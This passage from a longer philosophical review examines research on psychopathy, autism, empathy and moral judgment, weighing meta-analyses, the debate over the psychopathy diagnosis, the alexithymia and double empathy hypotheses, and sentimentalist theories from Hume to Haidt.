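| Giving the vaccine will kill some patients but save more. | Gives it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Giving the vaccine will kill more patients than it saves. | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A colleague is about to give a vaccine that will kill more than it saves. | Stops her | Stops her | Does nothing |
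| A colleague is about to give a vaccine that will kill some but save more. | Does nothing | Stops her | Does nothing |

No two columns are the same, so a person's answers across many dilemmas reveal what guides them. The model assumes that a participant answers according to consequences with probability *C*. If not, she answers according to the norm with probability *N*, and if neither guides her, she opts for inaction with probability *I*. In the first version, her chance of refusing is therefore

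(1 − *C*) × *N* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × *I*.

If *C* is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, she refuses 60% of the time. If *N* falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes, she refuses 52% of the time. She will look more concerned with saving lives, although she cares about them no more than before.

Luke, Neumann and Gawronski found roughly this pattern among 443 people. Those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and this lower sensitivity had distinct links to the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as manipulativeness and callousness. Psychopathy had no reliable relation to sensitivity to consequences or to a preference for inaction. So the people who were more willing to push the man probably minded breaking the rule less, rather than giving more weight to the number of lives saved or caring more about the greater good.

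A person may care less about a rule because he doesn't know that others hold it, or because he knows but doesn't agree. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate these explanations by asking some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that both are partly right.

Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. In the brain-imaging study *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people rated how wrong various everyday misdeeds were, and their ratings had no significant relation to psychopathic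 traits. A sample that small could reliably detect only a strong relation, so this result adds little by itself. The students' answers suggest a gap between judgment and motivation rather than a failure of judgment, although they show only what the students said they would do.

### What 66 studies of empathy found

*Do psychopathic persons lack empathy* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviews 66 studies in which 5,711 people took a version of the Psychopathy Checklist and a test of empathy. Of the 1,672 statistical results reported in these studies, 1,490 (about 89%) were not statistically significant. The review finds little evidence that people with high psychopathy scores differ in their capacity for empathy.

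Clinicians score psychopathy partly on callousness and lack of empathy, so many participants had high scores partly because a clinician had judged that they lacked empathy. If these participants do as well as anyone else on tests of empathy, either the clinicians' ratings or the tests are wrong. The review suggests that the ratings are wrong. *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, Palo Alto University's summary of the review, reports that other studies have found that clinicians have trouble scoring lack of remorse and empathy reliably.

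Counting null results does not show how large an effect is, though. A null result means only that a study could not confidently distinguish a relation from chance, and small studies often miss relations that exist. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of cognitive empathy, with 7,463 participants, and found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly worse at working out what others think or feel. The correlation was −.126, with a confidence interval from −.168 to −.083. A study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a relation that weak, and the typical study in the analysis had a chance of about 22%. About 78 in 100 such studies would therefore miss the relation, and someone who merely counted the results would conclude that it didn't exist.

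If there were no relation at all, by the usual standard about 5% of the results in the 2025 review would have been significant by chance. The review found 11%, which is still less than the 22% that a weak relation like the one Song and colleagues found might produce. This comparison is rough, because each study contributed many overlapping results. Larsen, McLaren and their co-authors attribute the excess over 5% to researchers who tried several analyses and reported whichever gave a significant result. Their best evidence is that larger, more powerful studies had a higher proportion of null results than weaker ones (89% against 81%), though powerful studies should find a real effect more often.

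The review did not estimate an average effect because more than a third of the studies left out statistics that the calculation needs, and the studies left more than a fifth of their results unreported. About half of the data would have been missing or guesswork. This is a fair reason not to calculate an average, but without one the review can't show that the average effect is zero.

The evidence can rule out a large deficit, at least in the abilities these tests measure. The 66 studies averaged 87 participants, and a study of that size would almost always detect a correlation of .5. So if people with high psychopathy scores were as insensitive to other people's feelings as Cleckley thought, most of the results should have been statistically significant.

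The tests may not measure what people feel. Many are questionnaires, on which anyone can claim to feel sorry for others, and lying is one of the traits that the PCL-R scores. The other tests in the review ask participants to name the emotion in a face or a video, which requires cognitive empathy, but a person could recognize fear without being moved by it.

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than answers to questions. In 1997 Blair and three colleagues showed pictures to prisoners and measured their sweating through changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. The 18 men with psychopathy, all of whom had killed someone, reacted less than other men to crying faces. They reacted as much as the others did to threats, such as a coiled snake, and to neutral objects, such as a rolling pin. This fits a weaker response to distress in particular, though not a complete lack of response, and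 the study included only 18 men with psychopathy.

Many researchers still treat low affective empathy as central to psychopathy. Radecki, Kiehl and Cecchetti (2023, revised 2025) call it a "hallmark" of the condition in a brain-imaging study of 804 prisoners. Whether people with psychopathy lack empathy may also depend on which psychopathic traits they have. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a study that linked callousness to weaker affective empathy and less concern for others. Self-centred people were less concerned for others but could share and understand their feelings fairly well, while antisocial people mainly had trouble understanding others' feelings. If this is right, people with the same total psychopathy score can differ in the kinds of empathy they lack, which is the difference philosophers care about. Like the results of Song and colleagues, it would also cast doubt on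 Bollard's view that people with psychopathy largely keep their cognitive empathy.

### Prisoners and students, raters and questionnaires

The people in these studies often have milder traits than the people philosophers have in mind. Fewer than one in ten participants in the 2016 analysis of moral judgment came from prison or psychiatric samples. Most of the others were students or members of the public, few of whom are likely to meet the threshold for psychopathy. In these groups, someone with a high psychopathy score may just be a bit more selfish or fearless than average.

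This would matter less if the relation were equally strong in both kinds of group. Neither Marshall and colleagues nor Song and colleagues found a significant difference between types of sample. In Song and colleagues' analysis, the correlation with cognitive empathy was −.170 in the community and −.107 in prisons and psychiatric institutions. Only the first was significant, but this does not show that the deficit is absent in institutions. The estimate there was so imprecise that the true figure could have been anywhere from about −.24 to slightly above zero, a range that includes the community figure.

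Prison studies are also hard to interpret because prisoners are more likely than students to have had head injuries, drug problems or long periods in isolation, any of which could affect how they respond to others. Comparing prisoners with psychopathy to other prisoners reduces this problem, but the other prisoners have usually committed crimes too and may themselves differ from the public.

It is less clear how much the results depend on who scores psychopathy. Trained raters can check what a person says against his records, whereas a questionnaire relies on his honesty and self-knowledge. Raters' scores for traits like callousness agree only modestly with what people report about themselves. Yet Song and colleagues found almost the same correlation between psychopathy and cognitive empathy with both methods, −.123 for raters and −.129 for questionnaires. In the analysis of moral judgment,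 the choice of questionnaire mattered more. Scores on one common questionnaire had a correlation of .30 with answers to the dilemmas, compared with .06 for another, possibly because the two measure different things.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, the lead author of the 2025 review, is a philosopher and forensic scientist at the University of Toronto. He thinks courts and prisons should stop using the diagnosis. In 2020 he, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research and concluded, as Sackris reports, that people with psychopathy appear "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments. Larsen's 2025 book, *Psychopathy Unmasked*, also criticizes other claims about psychopathy. In an interview for The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’*, he says that more than a hundred brain-imaging studies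 have found no consistent pattern. He also says that the belief that treatment makes people with psychopathy worse goes back to a 1992 study of a Canadian institution that had stripped its patients naked, shut them in a closet for days and given them hallucinogens.

The forensic psychologist Henry Richards replied that ethical clinicians give evidence for their scores, that many researchers already think people with psychopathy can benefit from treatment, and that Larsen has no better explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a doctor can show that a diagnosis is unsound without offering another, and a label that partly records how many crimes someone has committed doesn't explain those crimes.

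The defenders have a better case on violence. The Marshall Project reports Larsen's finding that prisoners with high scores are not significantly more likely to reoffend after release. But Song and colleagues cite a 2022 review that links psychopathy to a higher risk of aggression and violence in several kinds of group, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge in a 2025 review that checklist scores may be moderately correlated with such outcomes. Still, the PCL-R can predict some future violence without identifying people who lack empathy, because it counts past crimes, which predict future ones.

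If Larsen is right, the argument from psychopathy loses its premise about empathy and may also rely on the wrong group of people. It needs a group whose members all lack some emotion, but the PCL-R may pick out people with little in common except bad behaviour. A few of them might have hardly any feeling for others, which an average of the whole group would hide. In that case, philosophers should be asking about the moral agency of those few people rather than of everyone with the diagnosis.

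### Weak feelings, or no separate moral faculty?

Larsen was once less sceptical. In a paper first published in 2020, on whether people with psychopathy are morally impaired, he defended a milder form of the theory that psychopathy is a disorder of emotion. He argued that people with psychopathy obviously have emotions, because people who can't process emotion at all lose almost all motivation. Perhaps some of them feel every emotion more weakly, as a short-sighted person sees everything less sharply.

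On this theory, a moral judgment has a direction and a strength. Someone with weak emotions will still feel that murder is wrong, and that it is worse than theft, but will feel it less strongly. In most experiments, participants judge only whether an act is right or wrong, so the theory predicts no difference between people with psychopathy and others. The null results therefore don't count against it.

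Larsen's theory is hard to test because it predicts normal answers to most questions. He suggests asking how bad an act must be before people think it should be illegal. Most people would call it wrong to put blue ink in someone's shampoo but wouldn't want the police involved. People with weak emotions might think the same of more serious acts. As Larsen admits, though, if all their emotions were weakened to the same degree, they might describe and rank wrongs exactly as others do. Researchers would also need to choose people for their weak emotions instead of their checklist scores. The findings of Luke, Neumann and Gawronski fit his theory, since they found that moral norms had a weaker influence rather than none.

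Sackris gives a more radical explanation of the null results. He argues that for moral judgment to be impaired while other reasoning stayed intact, the brain would need a separate system for moral judgment or a set of specifically moral emotions. The evidence suggests that it has neither, and that people make moral judgments with the same general abilities they use for other judgments, such as what to eat. Someone whose emotions were too weak to support moral judgment should therefore also have trouble choosing lunch, but people with psychopathy don't.

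This is a good argument against a broken "moral centre" in the brain, for which researchers have proposed many conflicting locations, but it doesn't rule out a selective problem with moral judgment. A person who can't read faces will play poker badly, even though the brain has no poker centre. Similarly, someone who barely noticed other people's distress might reason normally about food and money but misjudge acts that hurt people. Blair's theory requires only this narrower deficit. The better reason to doubt his theory is that experiments have found little of the bad judgment it predicts.

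### Does a judgment that moves nobody count?

In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside prison, and the three groups drew much the same distinctions. The researchers concluded instead that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care. Marshall and her co-authors think something like this may be true.

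Internalists, who hold that a moral judgment must motivate the person who makes it, can't accept that description as it stands. Suppose a man finds a wallet and keeps it. He says that keeping it is wrong, that it would be wrong even if the law allowed it, and that it is worse than jaywalking because the owner may need the money. But he feels no reluctance. Externalists, who think a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it, will say that he judged the act wrong and didn't care. Internalists such as Michael Smith will say that he didn't really make a moral judgment. Prinz agrees, because he thinks moral judgments consist of emotional dispositions, and on his view the man only seems to understand morality.

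More testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that the man gives the right answers and isn't moved by them. If a brain scan showed no sign of emotion when he picked up the wallet, both sides would say they had expected that.

In 2016 Kumar proposed treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category like gold whose members share some underlying nature that scientists can discover. We can't work out whether a yellow nugget is gold from the meaning of the word, but a chemist can test it. Kumar thought a scientific account of moral judgment could similarly avoid assuming that either internalists or externalists are right. On that account, he argued, people with psychopathy make only "proto" moral judgments, so their capacity for moral judgment is partial.

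This is a sensible way to use evidence, but both parts of it are in doubt. The evidence that people with psychopathy fall short in moral judgment includes Blair's 1995 study, which later work has not supported. And Sackris, following Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, denies that moral judgments share an underlying nature. If he is right, no scientific discovery could settle whether the man with the wallet made a moral judgment, and people would have to choose how to use the term.

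Evidence can still show whether anyone is like this man. If Larsen's milder theory is correct, people with psychopathy feel some reluctance, however faint. Even strict internalists hold only that a moral judgment must move a person to some degree, so these people would not be counterexamples to internalism, and internalists would have no reason to deny that people with psychopathy make moral judgments.

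The man's moral agency depends partly on whether he can change what he does because of the reasons he has just given, not on what we call his opinion about the wallet. If he sometimes returns wallets because their owners need the money, he has that ability, even if he didn't use it this time. If he never does so, however clearly he sees the reason, externalists should doubt his moral agency too. Questionnaires about trolley problems can't show whether he ever returns wallets for this reason.

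## What do studies of autistic people show about empathy and moral judgment?

Barnbaum thinks autistic people are not full moral agents and Kennett thinks some of them are, but both assume that autistic people lack empathy. Bollard thinks they lack cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. Psychologists can measure empathy, unlike much else in the dispute, and they have now tested thousands of autistic people.

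### Understanding feelings and sharing them

In *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, Song, Nie and colleagues (2019) pooled 51 studies of 2,095 autistic and 2,869 non-autistic people. They distinguished cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or feels, from two kinds of affective empathy: concern for a person who is suffering, and sharing what a person feels. They also separated questionnaires, in which people usually describe themselves, from tasks that test how people respond on the spot. The table shows the difference between the average scores of autistic and non-autistic participants, in standard deviations.

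| | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what others think or feel | 1.03 lower | 0.62 lower |
| Concern for someone who is suffering | 0.51 lower | 0.43 lower |
| Sharing what others feel | 0.60 higher | 0.22 lower (not significant) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.03 means that about 85 in 100 non-autistic people score above the average autistic person. With a gap of 0.43, about 67 in 100 do, and with no gap, 50 would. So autistic people have substantial difficulty with cognitive empathy on average, at least as these studies measure it. The difference in concern is smaller, and the two groups overlap a great deal.

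The figure suggesting that autistic people share feelings *more* than others is the least trustworthy in the table. Almost all the studies behind it used a questionnaire scale that measures how uncomfortable a person becomes in distressing situations. A man who panics when he sees a car crash may score high while thinking only of himself. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) suggests that studies of affective empathy in autism may disagree so much because some measure distress, some measure concern, and some add the two together.

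In one of the pooled studies, by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues, the results depended on how empathy was measured. Seventeen autistic adults and 18 others looked at photographs of people in emotional situations. The autistic adults were somewhat worse at saying what the people in the photographs felt, averaging 11.9 against 13.1. But they reported about as much concern for those people as the others did, averaging 6.3 against 6.2. On a questionnaire, the same autistic adults had described themselves as clearly less concerned about other people than the comparison group did. They may have underrated themselves, or the photographs may have made suffering more obvious than it is in everyday life.

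Later analyses also found a bigger difference in cognitive than in affective empathy. Fatima and Babu (2023) pooled 35 studies and found a gap of 1.26 in cognitive empathy and 0.58 in affective empathy. Psychology Today's *The Autism and Empathy Myth* describes a larger analysis, of 226 studies and more than 57,000 people, that found the same pattern. In the highest-quality studies, the difference in affective empathy was no longer significant. That doesn't prove there is no difference, but it would be a strange result if autistic people had no affective empathy.

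### What do the tests count as empathy?

In a 2020 editorial for the journal *Autism*, the psychologists Sue Fletcher-Watson and Geoff Bird divide empathy into four steps: noticing that someone feels something, interpreting the feeling correctly, feeling it too (affective empathy), and responding. Suppose a woman at a bus stop has just had bad news. One man doesn't look up from his book. Another sees her face and thinks she is tired. A third knows she is grieving and is unmoved. A fourth feels awful for her but doesn't know what to say to a stranger, so he says nothing. None of them comforts her, but only the third man shows a lack of affective empathy.

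Many studies use measures that can't distinguish between these men. The Empathy Quotient, a popular questionnaire, includes questions about whether seeing people cry upsets you and whether you would tell a friend the truth about a bad haircut, and researchers usually add up all the answers. According to Psychology Today, such single-score questionnaires produce the largest differences between autistic and non-autistic people. Some tasks have similar problems. Several of the studies of concern for others that Song and colleagues pooled observed children of about two, and a toddler who doesn't react to an adult's distress may not have noticed it.

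However, the difference remains when researchers use better questionnaires. In *Empathy and Autism*, Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024) gave 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic adults a questionnaire that avoids figurative language, such as being "touched" by something. One question is whether seeing or hearing someone who is sad makes you sad too. The team checked that the questions worked in much the same way in both groups. After allowing for age and gender, the autistic adults scored 1.08 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy, 1.03 lower on sharing pleasant emotions and 0.51 lower on sharing unpleasant ones. Sharing unpleasant emotions matters most for morality, since cruelty and neglect cause them.

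Individual scores vary a lot around these averages. The autistic adults averaged 10.9 points out of 25 for sharing unpleasant emotions and the non-autistic adults averaged 12.2, but the autistic adults' scores were more spread out. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in ten of the autistic adults shared unpleasant emotions more than the average non-autistic adult did. Brett and colleagues propose an "empathy heterogeneity hypothesis" that autistic people differ from one another in affective empathy more than non-autistic people do. If that is right, no claim about what "the autistic person" feels for others would be true of everyone with the diagnosis.

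Some newer evidence is less favourable to Bollard. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* (2024), 34 autistic adults and 33 others read short descriptions of emotional situations and imagined either themselves or someone else in them. The autistic adults scored lower on both cognitive and affective empathy. They also reacted less when they imagined the events happening to themselves, which helped to explain the other differences. A man who wouldn't be very upset to lose his own job may feel little when a friend loses hers, without being indifferent to other people in particular. The researchers also scored the answers against average responses, so someone whose feelings were strong but unusual could lose points.

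To address part of this problem, Santiesteban and colleagues (2021), in *Individuals with Autism Share Others' Emotions*, distinguished feeling what another person feels from feeling what one *thinks* the other person feels. A woman who mistakes her brother's fear for anger and becomes angry herself has misread him but has still shared the emotion she thought he felt. After the researchers accounted for alexithymia, autistic adults did as well as others in both respects.

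### The alexithymia hypothesis

Scientific American's *People with Autism Can Read Emotions, Feel Empathy* reports that psychologists began to doubt the usual view of autism when autistic volunteers and their families told them that autistic people do show empathy. Alexithymia, or trouble identifying one's own emotions, may explain the conflicting evidence. In 2013 Geoff Bird and Richard Cook proposed that alexithymia, which many autistic people also have, causes the emotional difficulties researchers had attributed to autism.

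In *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia estimated that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5% of non-autistic people. A difference between ordinary autistic and non-autistic samples may therefore be due to alexithymia rather than autism. Researchers have to measure alexithymia in both groups to separate the two effects.

Bird and his colleagues had done this in 2010, when they scanned the brains of 18 autistic adults and 18 others while someone close to them received a painful shock. In both groups, people with more alexithymia showed a weaker response in the insula, a brain region that responds both to one's own pain and to other people's. Autism made no further difference. The hypothesis predicts this result, although the study was small and a response in the insula is only indirect evidence of what someone feels.

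The hypothesis works less well for cognitive empathy. Brett and colleagues report that alexithymia seems to explain part, but perhaps not all, of the difference between autistic and non-autistic people. This is plausible, because someone might know what he feels and still find other people's faces hard to read.

If Bird and Cook are right, philosophers who want to know whether moral agency depends on emotional capacities should look at alexithymia instead of autism. But alexithymia seems unlikely to prevent anyone from being a moral agent. About one in 20 non-autistic people have it, and nobody suggests that we should stop holding them responsible for what they do. They also have emotions, even if they struggle to name them.

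### Misunderstanding in both directions

In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed another explanation, which he called the "double empathy problem". Autistic and non-autistic people have different experiences and ways of communicating, so each group finds the other hard to understand. Suppose a man tells an autistic colleague about his divorce, and she looks at the floor because that helps her listen. He wrongly concludes that she is bored. His mistake is as bad as any she has made about him, but psychologists are likely to report only hers.

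Psychologists have found some evidence that the difficulty is mutual. Brett and colleagues cite a study in which non-autistic people were worse at working out what autistic people had in mind. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a review of studies, reports that observers tend to form worse first impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people. A bad first impression gives people less reason to try to understand someone better, though it is not quite the same as a misunderstanding, since they can understand a person and still dislike him.

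The double empathy account also casts doubt on what tests of cognitive empathy measure. In daily life, and probably in the laboratory, autistic people mostly have to interpret the feelings of people who are not autistic. A questionnaire item about whether you can tell when "someone" is sad doesn't specify whether that person is autistic. Brett and colleagues suggest asking about autistic and non-autistic people separately. If the double empathy account is right, autistic people should be better at interpreting the feelings of other autistic people. Critical Neurodiversity says that several studies have found that autistic people get on better with one another than non-autistic people do with them.

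Psychologists disagree about how far this evidence goes. In 2024, Lucy Livingston and colleagues urged caution about the hypothesis, although they thought it offered promising insights. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, replied that autism research urgently needs an alternative of this kind. The evidence already makes it likely that misunderstanding is partly mutual, so tests with non-autistic faces and characters may exaggerate autistic people's difficulties. The stronger claim, that mutual misunderstanding accounts for the whole gap in cognitive empathy, would need much more evidence.

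### Judging rules and accidents

In 1996, a year after his study of men with psychopathy, Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional task and found that they distinguished moral rules from conventions. Even the children who failed tests of whether they understood that another person can have a false belief made the distinction. Blair took this to mean that a child can respond to a victim's distress, and so see that hurting people is especially wrong, without being good at working out what other people think.

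*Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning in Autism* (2018) summarizes later research and reports that this ability is mostly intact in autistic people. But it also describes a study that added hygiene rules, in which autistic participants did not distinguish moral misdeeds from unhygienic ones. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, point out that a child could do well on the original task just by paying attention to consequences. Hitting hurts somebody and talking in class doesn't, so the child doesn't need to think about what anyone intended.

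This is a fair objection to using the task to test whether children understand intentions, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that autistic children make genuine moral judgments. A girl who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, has given a good moral reason.

Accidents are a better test of whether people take intentions into account. In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to judge people in short stories. In one of them, Janet and a neighbour are kayaking among jellyfish, and the neighbour asks whether it is safe to swim. Janet has read that the local jellyfish are harmless, so she tells her neighbour to go ahead. In fact they are poisonous, and the neighbour is stung and dies. By changing what Janet believes and what happens to the neighbour, the researchers could produce four versions:

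| | The neighbour is unharmed | The neighbour dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Janet thinks the jellyfish are harmless** | Nothing wrong | Accidental harm |
| **Janet thinks they are poisonous** | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

The two groups gave similar verdicts in three of the four kinds of case, but the autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly. Non-autistic adults thought harming someone by accident was less wrong than trying to harm someone and failing. The autistic adults did not reliably judge the two differently, although they had done as well as other people on a separate test of understanding false beliefs. It seems they could work out what Janet believed, but gave her innocent belief less weight than her neighbour's death.

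It would be unjust to blame Janet as if she had meant to kill her neighbour, but giving weight to outcomes is common. A driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian usually gets a heavier sentence than one who does so on an empty street, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is fair. A participant might also think that Janet should have checked before advising anyone to swim among jellyfish. So the result suggests that some autistic adults find it harder to use information about intentions, or weigh it differently, when they judge accidents, but not that they can't tell right from wrong.

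### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) asked autistic adults about dilemmas in which they would have to harm someone with their own hands for the greater good. On average, the autistic adults gave much the same answers as other people.

However, two opposing tendencies seem to have cancelled each other out. Autistic adults with more alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice the victim, which the researchers linked to lower concern for the victim. Those with more autistic traits were less willing, which the researchers linked to greater distress in demanding social situations. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, one participant might feel little for the man on the bridge and agree to sacrifice him, while another might find the situation unbearable and refuse.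 Their answers would average out to an ordinary level of willingness, even though neither participant's response was typical.

Patil and his colleagues used correlations, so they can't be sure that either trait caused the participants' answers. But their results suggest that it isn't safe to infer ordinary feelings from ordinary answers. They also count against the idea that emotional differences in autism all work against morality, because participants with more autistic traits were more reluctant to hurt someone.

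In *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments of Moral Acceptability*, Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) studied a more ordinary kind of wrong, saying things that might cause a listener an emotion such as fear. They asked autistic and non-autistic people, in groups matched for alexithymia, whether each remark would be acceptable and which emotion it would cause. Judgments of acceptability varied with alexithymia among the non-autistic people but not among the autistic people, who did not seem to base their judgments on the listener's emotion. Autism itself did not predict what people considered acceptable.

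This finding helps Kennett more than her anecdotes about Sinclair and Grandin do. It suggests that some autistic people can reach ordinary moral verdicts while relying less on emotion. For instance, they might remember a rule against threatening people or think about what a threat is for. The experiment can't show which they did, and it doesn't show that they felt nothing as they did it.

Studies of broader moral concerns also find more similarity than difference. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (2022), Dempsey, Moore and colleagues write that autistic and neurotypical people make similar moral judgments, but that many researchers treat subtle differences as deficits. They designed their study with members of the autistic community and compared 25 autistic children with 23 neurotypical children. The two groups made similar judgments about several kinds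 of wrong, including harm, unfairness and disloyalty.

Nearly all this research is about what people say. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (2024) acknowledges that it studied only judgments and calls for research on behaviour. It also suggests that autistic and non-autistic people may judge alike in calm situations but differently in more emotional ones, and cites a study that found differences in life-or-death dilemmas. The results of Patil and his colleagues are some evidence against this, since their dilemmas were highly emotional and autistic participants' answers were still typical on average.

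### Barnbaum and her critics

In 2008, Barnbaum made the strongest claim against autistic people's moral agency. In *Understanding empathy through a study of autistic life writing*, Stenning (2020), herself autistic, reports that Barnbaum treats autism as the "limit case" of full moral agency. On this view, autistic people make moral judgments by following rules automatically or copying other people, without fully understanding why an act is wrong. *Critical Neurodiversity* attributes to Barnbaum the even stronger view that autistic people have no moral capacity and are outside the moral community.

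Stenning replies partly by disputing the evidence. She says Barnbaum relied on Simon Baron-Cohen's theory that autistic people have a deficit in cognitive empathy. But when people hear that someone lacks empathy, they usually think of affective empathy and imagine a person who doesn't care. Studies published since Barnbaum's book support Stenning on this point. They also count against the claim that autistic people only follow rules, since they show that most autistic people can tell moral rules from conventions.

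Stenning also objects that researchers have defined empathy and morality by what comes naturally to non-autistic people, and then found that autistic people fall short. One of her examples is Greta Thunberg, the autistic climate activist, who says that she sees climate change in black and white while other people call it an existential threat and carry on as before. Stenning argues that if Barnbaum were right, Thunberg would either be parroting other people's moral judgments or not be autistic.

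Even if Thunberg is an exception, Barnbaum's claim, as Stenning reports it, is about autism itself, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. The example also suggests that some moral problems don't require much skill in reading faces. Someone who worries about flooding in the next century has to care about people she will never meet, and being good at reading the people around her may even make her less willing to annoy them. Stenning doesn't need to show that autistic people are better at such problems than others, and replacing a stereotype of coldness with one of moral purity would be a mistake.

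Critical Neurodiversity uses the double empathy problem to apply Barnbaum's argument to non-autistic people. If moral agency requires empathy, and non-autistic people struggle to empathize with autistic people, then non-autistic people's moral agency is limited too, at least in how they treat autistic people. The post calls this the "double moral agency problem". It adds that non-autistic people's limitation may be more serious, because they are in the majority and can usually ignore autistic people's needs.

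This works well as a reply to Barnbaum, because anyone who accepts her standard has to apply it to everyone, but it is less convincing as an account of moral agency. If a headteacher doesn't understand why an autistic boy can't bear the noise in the canteen, and punishes him for leaving, we think she should have asked him, not that she is less of a moral agent. A reader who commented on the post similarly said that many failures of empathy are moral failings rather than a lack of ability. The same is true when an autistic person misunderstands someone, except that he may already have tried much harder to understand.

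Stenning notes that people often don't believe autistic people's reports of violence or abuse, partly because they think autistic people can't make moral judgments. This harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence for Barnbaum's claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### What is left of the two arguments?

If autistic people typically have affective empathy, the argument from deficits can only be about cognitive empathy. Its first premise would then be true on average, since autistic people have more difficulty working out what others think and feel. But its defenders would also have to show that a person with this much difficulty can't be a full moral agent. According to the 2019 questionnaire figures, about 15% of non-autistic people have at least as much difficulty as the average autistic person, and we hold them responsible like anyone else. The evidence supports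 only the conclusion that people who find others hard to read will sometimes misjudge what others need or whether they meant any harm, and a moral agent can make such mistakes.

Cognitive empathy need not involve feeling, so even if it were essential to moral agency, that would not show that moral agency depends on feeling. Damm's argument requires autistic people to be deficient in some emotion that is necessary for moral agency, but research on empathy has not identified one that they generally lack.

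Kennett's counterexample has the same problem. It requires people who lack affective empathy but are still moral agents. Most autistic people don't lack affective empathy, so they can't show that moral agency is possible without it. Bollard was broadly right about this, although she may have underestimated the average difference in concern between autistic and non-autistic people.

Kennett could still find her counterexample among individuals. Affective empathy varies so much among autistic people that some probably have very little, as some non-autistic people do. Researchers could look for these people with tasks that make other people's feelings obvious, check that alexithymia doesn't explain their answers, and then study how they behave. Kennett would have her example if a woman, autistic or not, felt nothing at a colleague's distress but still owned up to a mistake for which he was about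 to lose his job, because she thought it unfair to let him take the blame.

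## Does moral judgment in general depend on emotion?

Kennett needs to find only one moral agent who lacks one kind of feeling. Many philosophers and psychologists make the much broader claim that everyone's moral judgments depend on some kind of emotion. They can look for evidence in ordinary people as well as in people with a diagnosis.

In the eighteenth century, Hume gave the classic version of the claim that moral judgment depends on emotion. He thought that beliefs alone cannot move us to act. For example, a council can work out by reason that closing a night shelter will leave people sleeping outdoors in January. On Hume's view, this gives the council no grounds for keeping the shelter open unless somebody cares about those people.

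Hume thought that calm feelings, corrected by reflection, should guide moral judgment, rather than gut reactions. As Mackenzie explains in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, he compared moral feelings to eyesight. We learn that a distant tower is bigger than it looks, and we can learn in the same way that a stranger's suffering matters more than our faint sympathy suggests.

Jesse Prinz defends a stronger modern version. According to Eggers, Prinz argues that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and that moral judgments must therefore consist of emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes this view from the more modest claim that emotions explain why we make the moral judgments we do. Eggers rejects Prinz's inference, but the two premises are still worth testing. If emotion is sufficient, making people feel an emotion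 should lead them to condemn things. If it is necessary, people with blunted emotions should have trouble making moral judgments.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not why

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They say the pair will suffer for it, although the story rules this out. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it's wrong.

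Haidt concludes that moral judgment usually starts with a quick intuition. In his view, reasoning comes later, when someone asks for a justification, and is mainly used to influence other people's intuitions. He compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. He thinks people can reason their way to a new moral opinion in private, but rarely do.

In support, he cites interviews he and two colleagues conducted in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said nobody was hurt, yet they usually still called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it was harmful.

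Other researchers doubt that people really accept that such acts are harmless. One team asked participants about a dinner guest who spits into his napkin. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reports that participants' verdicts depended more on whether they thought his behaviour had affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it.

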